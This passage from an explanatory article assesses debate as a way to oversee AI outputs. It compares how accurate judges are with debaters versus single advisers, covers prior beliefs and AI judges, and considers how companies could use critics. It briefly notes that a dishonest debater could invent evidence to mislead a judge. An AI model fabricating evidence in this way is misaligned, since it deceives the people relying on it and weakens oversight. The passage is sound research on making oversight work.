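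However, the debaters could show quotes that software had checked against the story. When the researchers removed this check, the AI judges did worse, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent evidence. Judges also couldn't read the story themselves, so the debaters could tell them a lot they didn't know. The Google DeepMind raters could search the web themselves, which may be another reason why two opposing fact-checks helped them so little.

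### The adviser who is wrong half the time

An evaluator can easily do better than a single adviser who is wrong half the time. Most AI models that companies would consider using are right far more often, so an evaluator who accepted their answers without checking them would already do well.

In the New York experiment, judges accepted the wrong answer from 40% of dishonest human advisers. Since the judges were right 74% of the time overall, they must have accepted the right answer from about 88% of honest advisers. The table shows how accurate the judges would be if these rates stayed the same but advisers were right more often.

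| How often the adviser is right | Accuracy of a judge with this adviser | Accuracy of accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 87% | 95% |

Judges in debates were right 84% of the time, so a single adviser would need to be right about 86% of the time to match them. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where the model was right 75% of the time, reading arguments for both answers did not clearly improve accuracy.

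But accuracy doesn't show which kinds of mistake judges make. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and judges do as well as they did in New York whichever answer is right. After debates, they would accept 16 wrong answers and reject 144 right ones. With a single adviser, they would accept 40 wrong answers and reject 108 right ones. Debate would therefore prevent 24 misses but cause 36 more false alarms. Judges would also be better at telling right answers from wrong ones after debates, with a d′ of about 2.0 compared with 1.4, so they wouldn't just be readier to reject answers.

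Accepting every answer would avoid all the false alarms but miss all 100 errors. Debate is therefore most useful when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. The comparison may understate debate's value, because a judge who knows an adviser is usually right will probably question the adviser less and miss more errors.

### When the judge already has an opinion

The judges in New York knew nothing about the story, so in 91% of debates they started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Someone who hopes or expects that an output is right doesn't start out neutral.

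*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied people who did have prior beliefs. The experiments involved 507 judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two more specific claims, read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

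After a debate, the share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (53 of 92; p = .028). With a single adviser, who again argued for each answer equally often, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% (39 of 80). The improvement after a debate is encouraging, but the debate group started ten points lower, and people who start below 50% can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. Chance could also produce the gap between the two groups' final scores, and 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than guessing.

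Judges who were less confident before the debate improved by about four percentage points more than those who were more confident. This would fit the idea that debate works best on people who haven't made up their minds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because judges had to choose between two claims, the results don't show separately how often they missed errors and how often they rejected sound outputs.

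When the researchers combined several people's judgments and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. A company that uses debate might therefore do better to collect separate verdicts than to have its reviewers confer.

Results with AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. AI judges may also share the debaters' errors, since models often make the same mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a more favourable case for using AI judges to score other models' answers during training.

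### When opposition helps

A reviewer who is looking for faults helps most when other people can check the faults she reports. The outsider who tested Sakana's kernels may have enjoyed proving the company wrong, but that didn't matter once others could rerun the code. The best results from AI assistance also depended on quotes that people could check. A company could require reviewers to identify the exact passage they object to and explain how to test the objection, for instance "the table gives 12 of 40, which is 30%". It could still accept objections to tone or reasoning, but it should expect more disputes about them.

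The judge should also see the objections before she commits to a decision. If a manager has already announced that a model is ready, she may treat each objection as an obstacle and look for a reason to dismiss it. The evidence for this is weaker, since nobody has compared debates held before and after such an announcement. This doesn't conflict with the advice to answer first, because a judge can work out the important figures herself without deciding whether the whole output should pass.

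False alarms matter more as outputs improve. Suppose the critic from the first table reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are flawed. She raises 45 valid objections and 380 invalid ones, so only about one in nine is valid. Because valid objections are rare, the judge may start to dismiss them, just as searchers miss rare targets. A company could measure this by giving the critic some outputs that experts have found to be sound and others with planted errors, then recording how often the judge accepts her objections to each. If hardly any of the critic's less confident objections turn out to be valid, the company can stop sending them to the judge.
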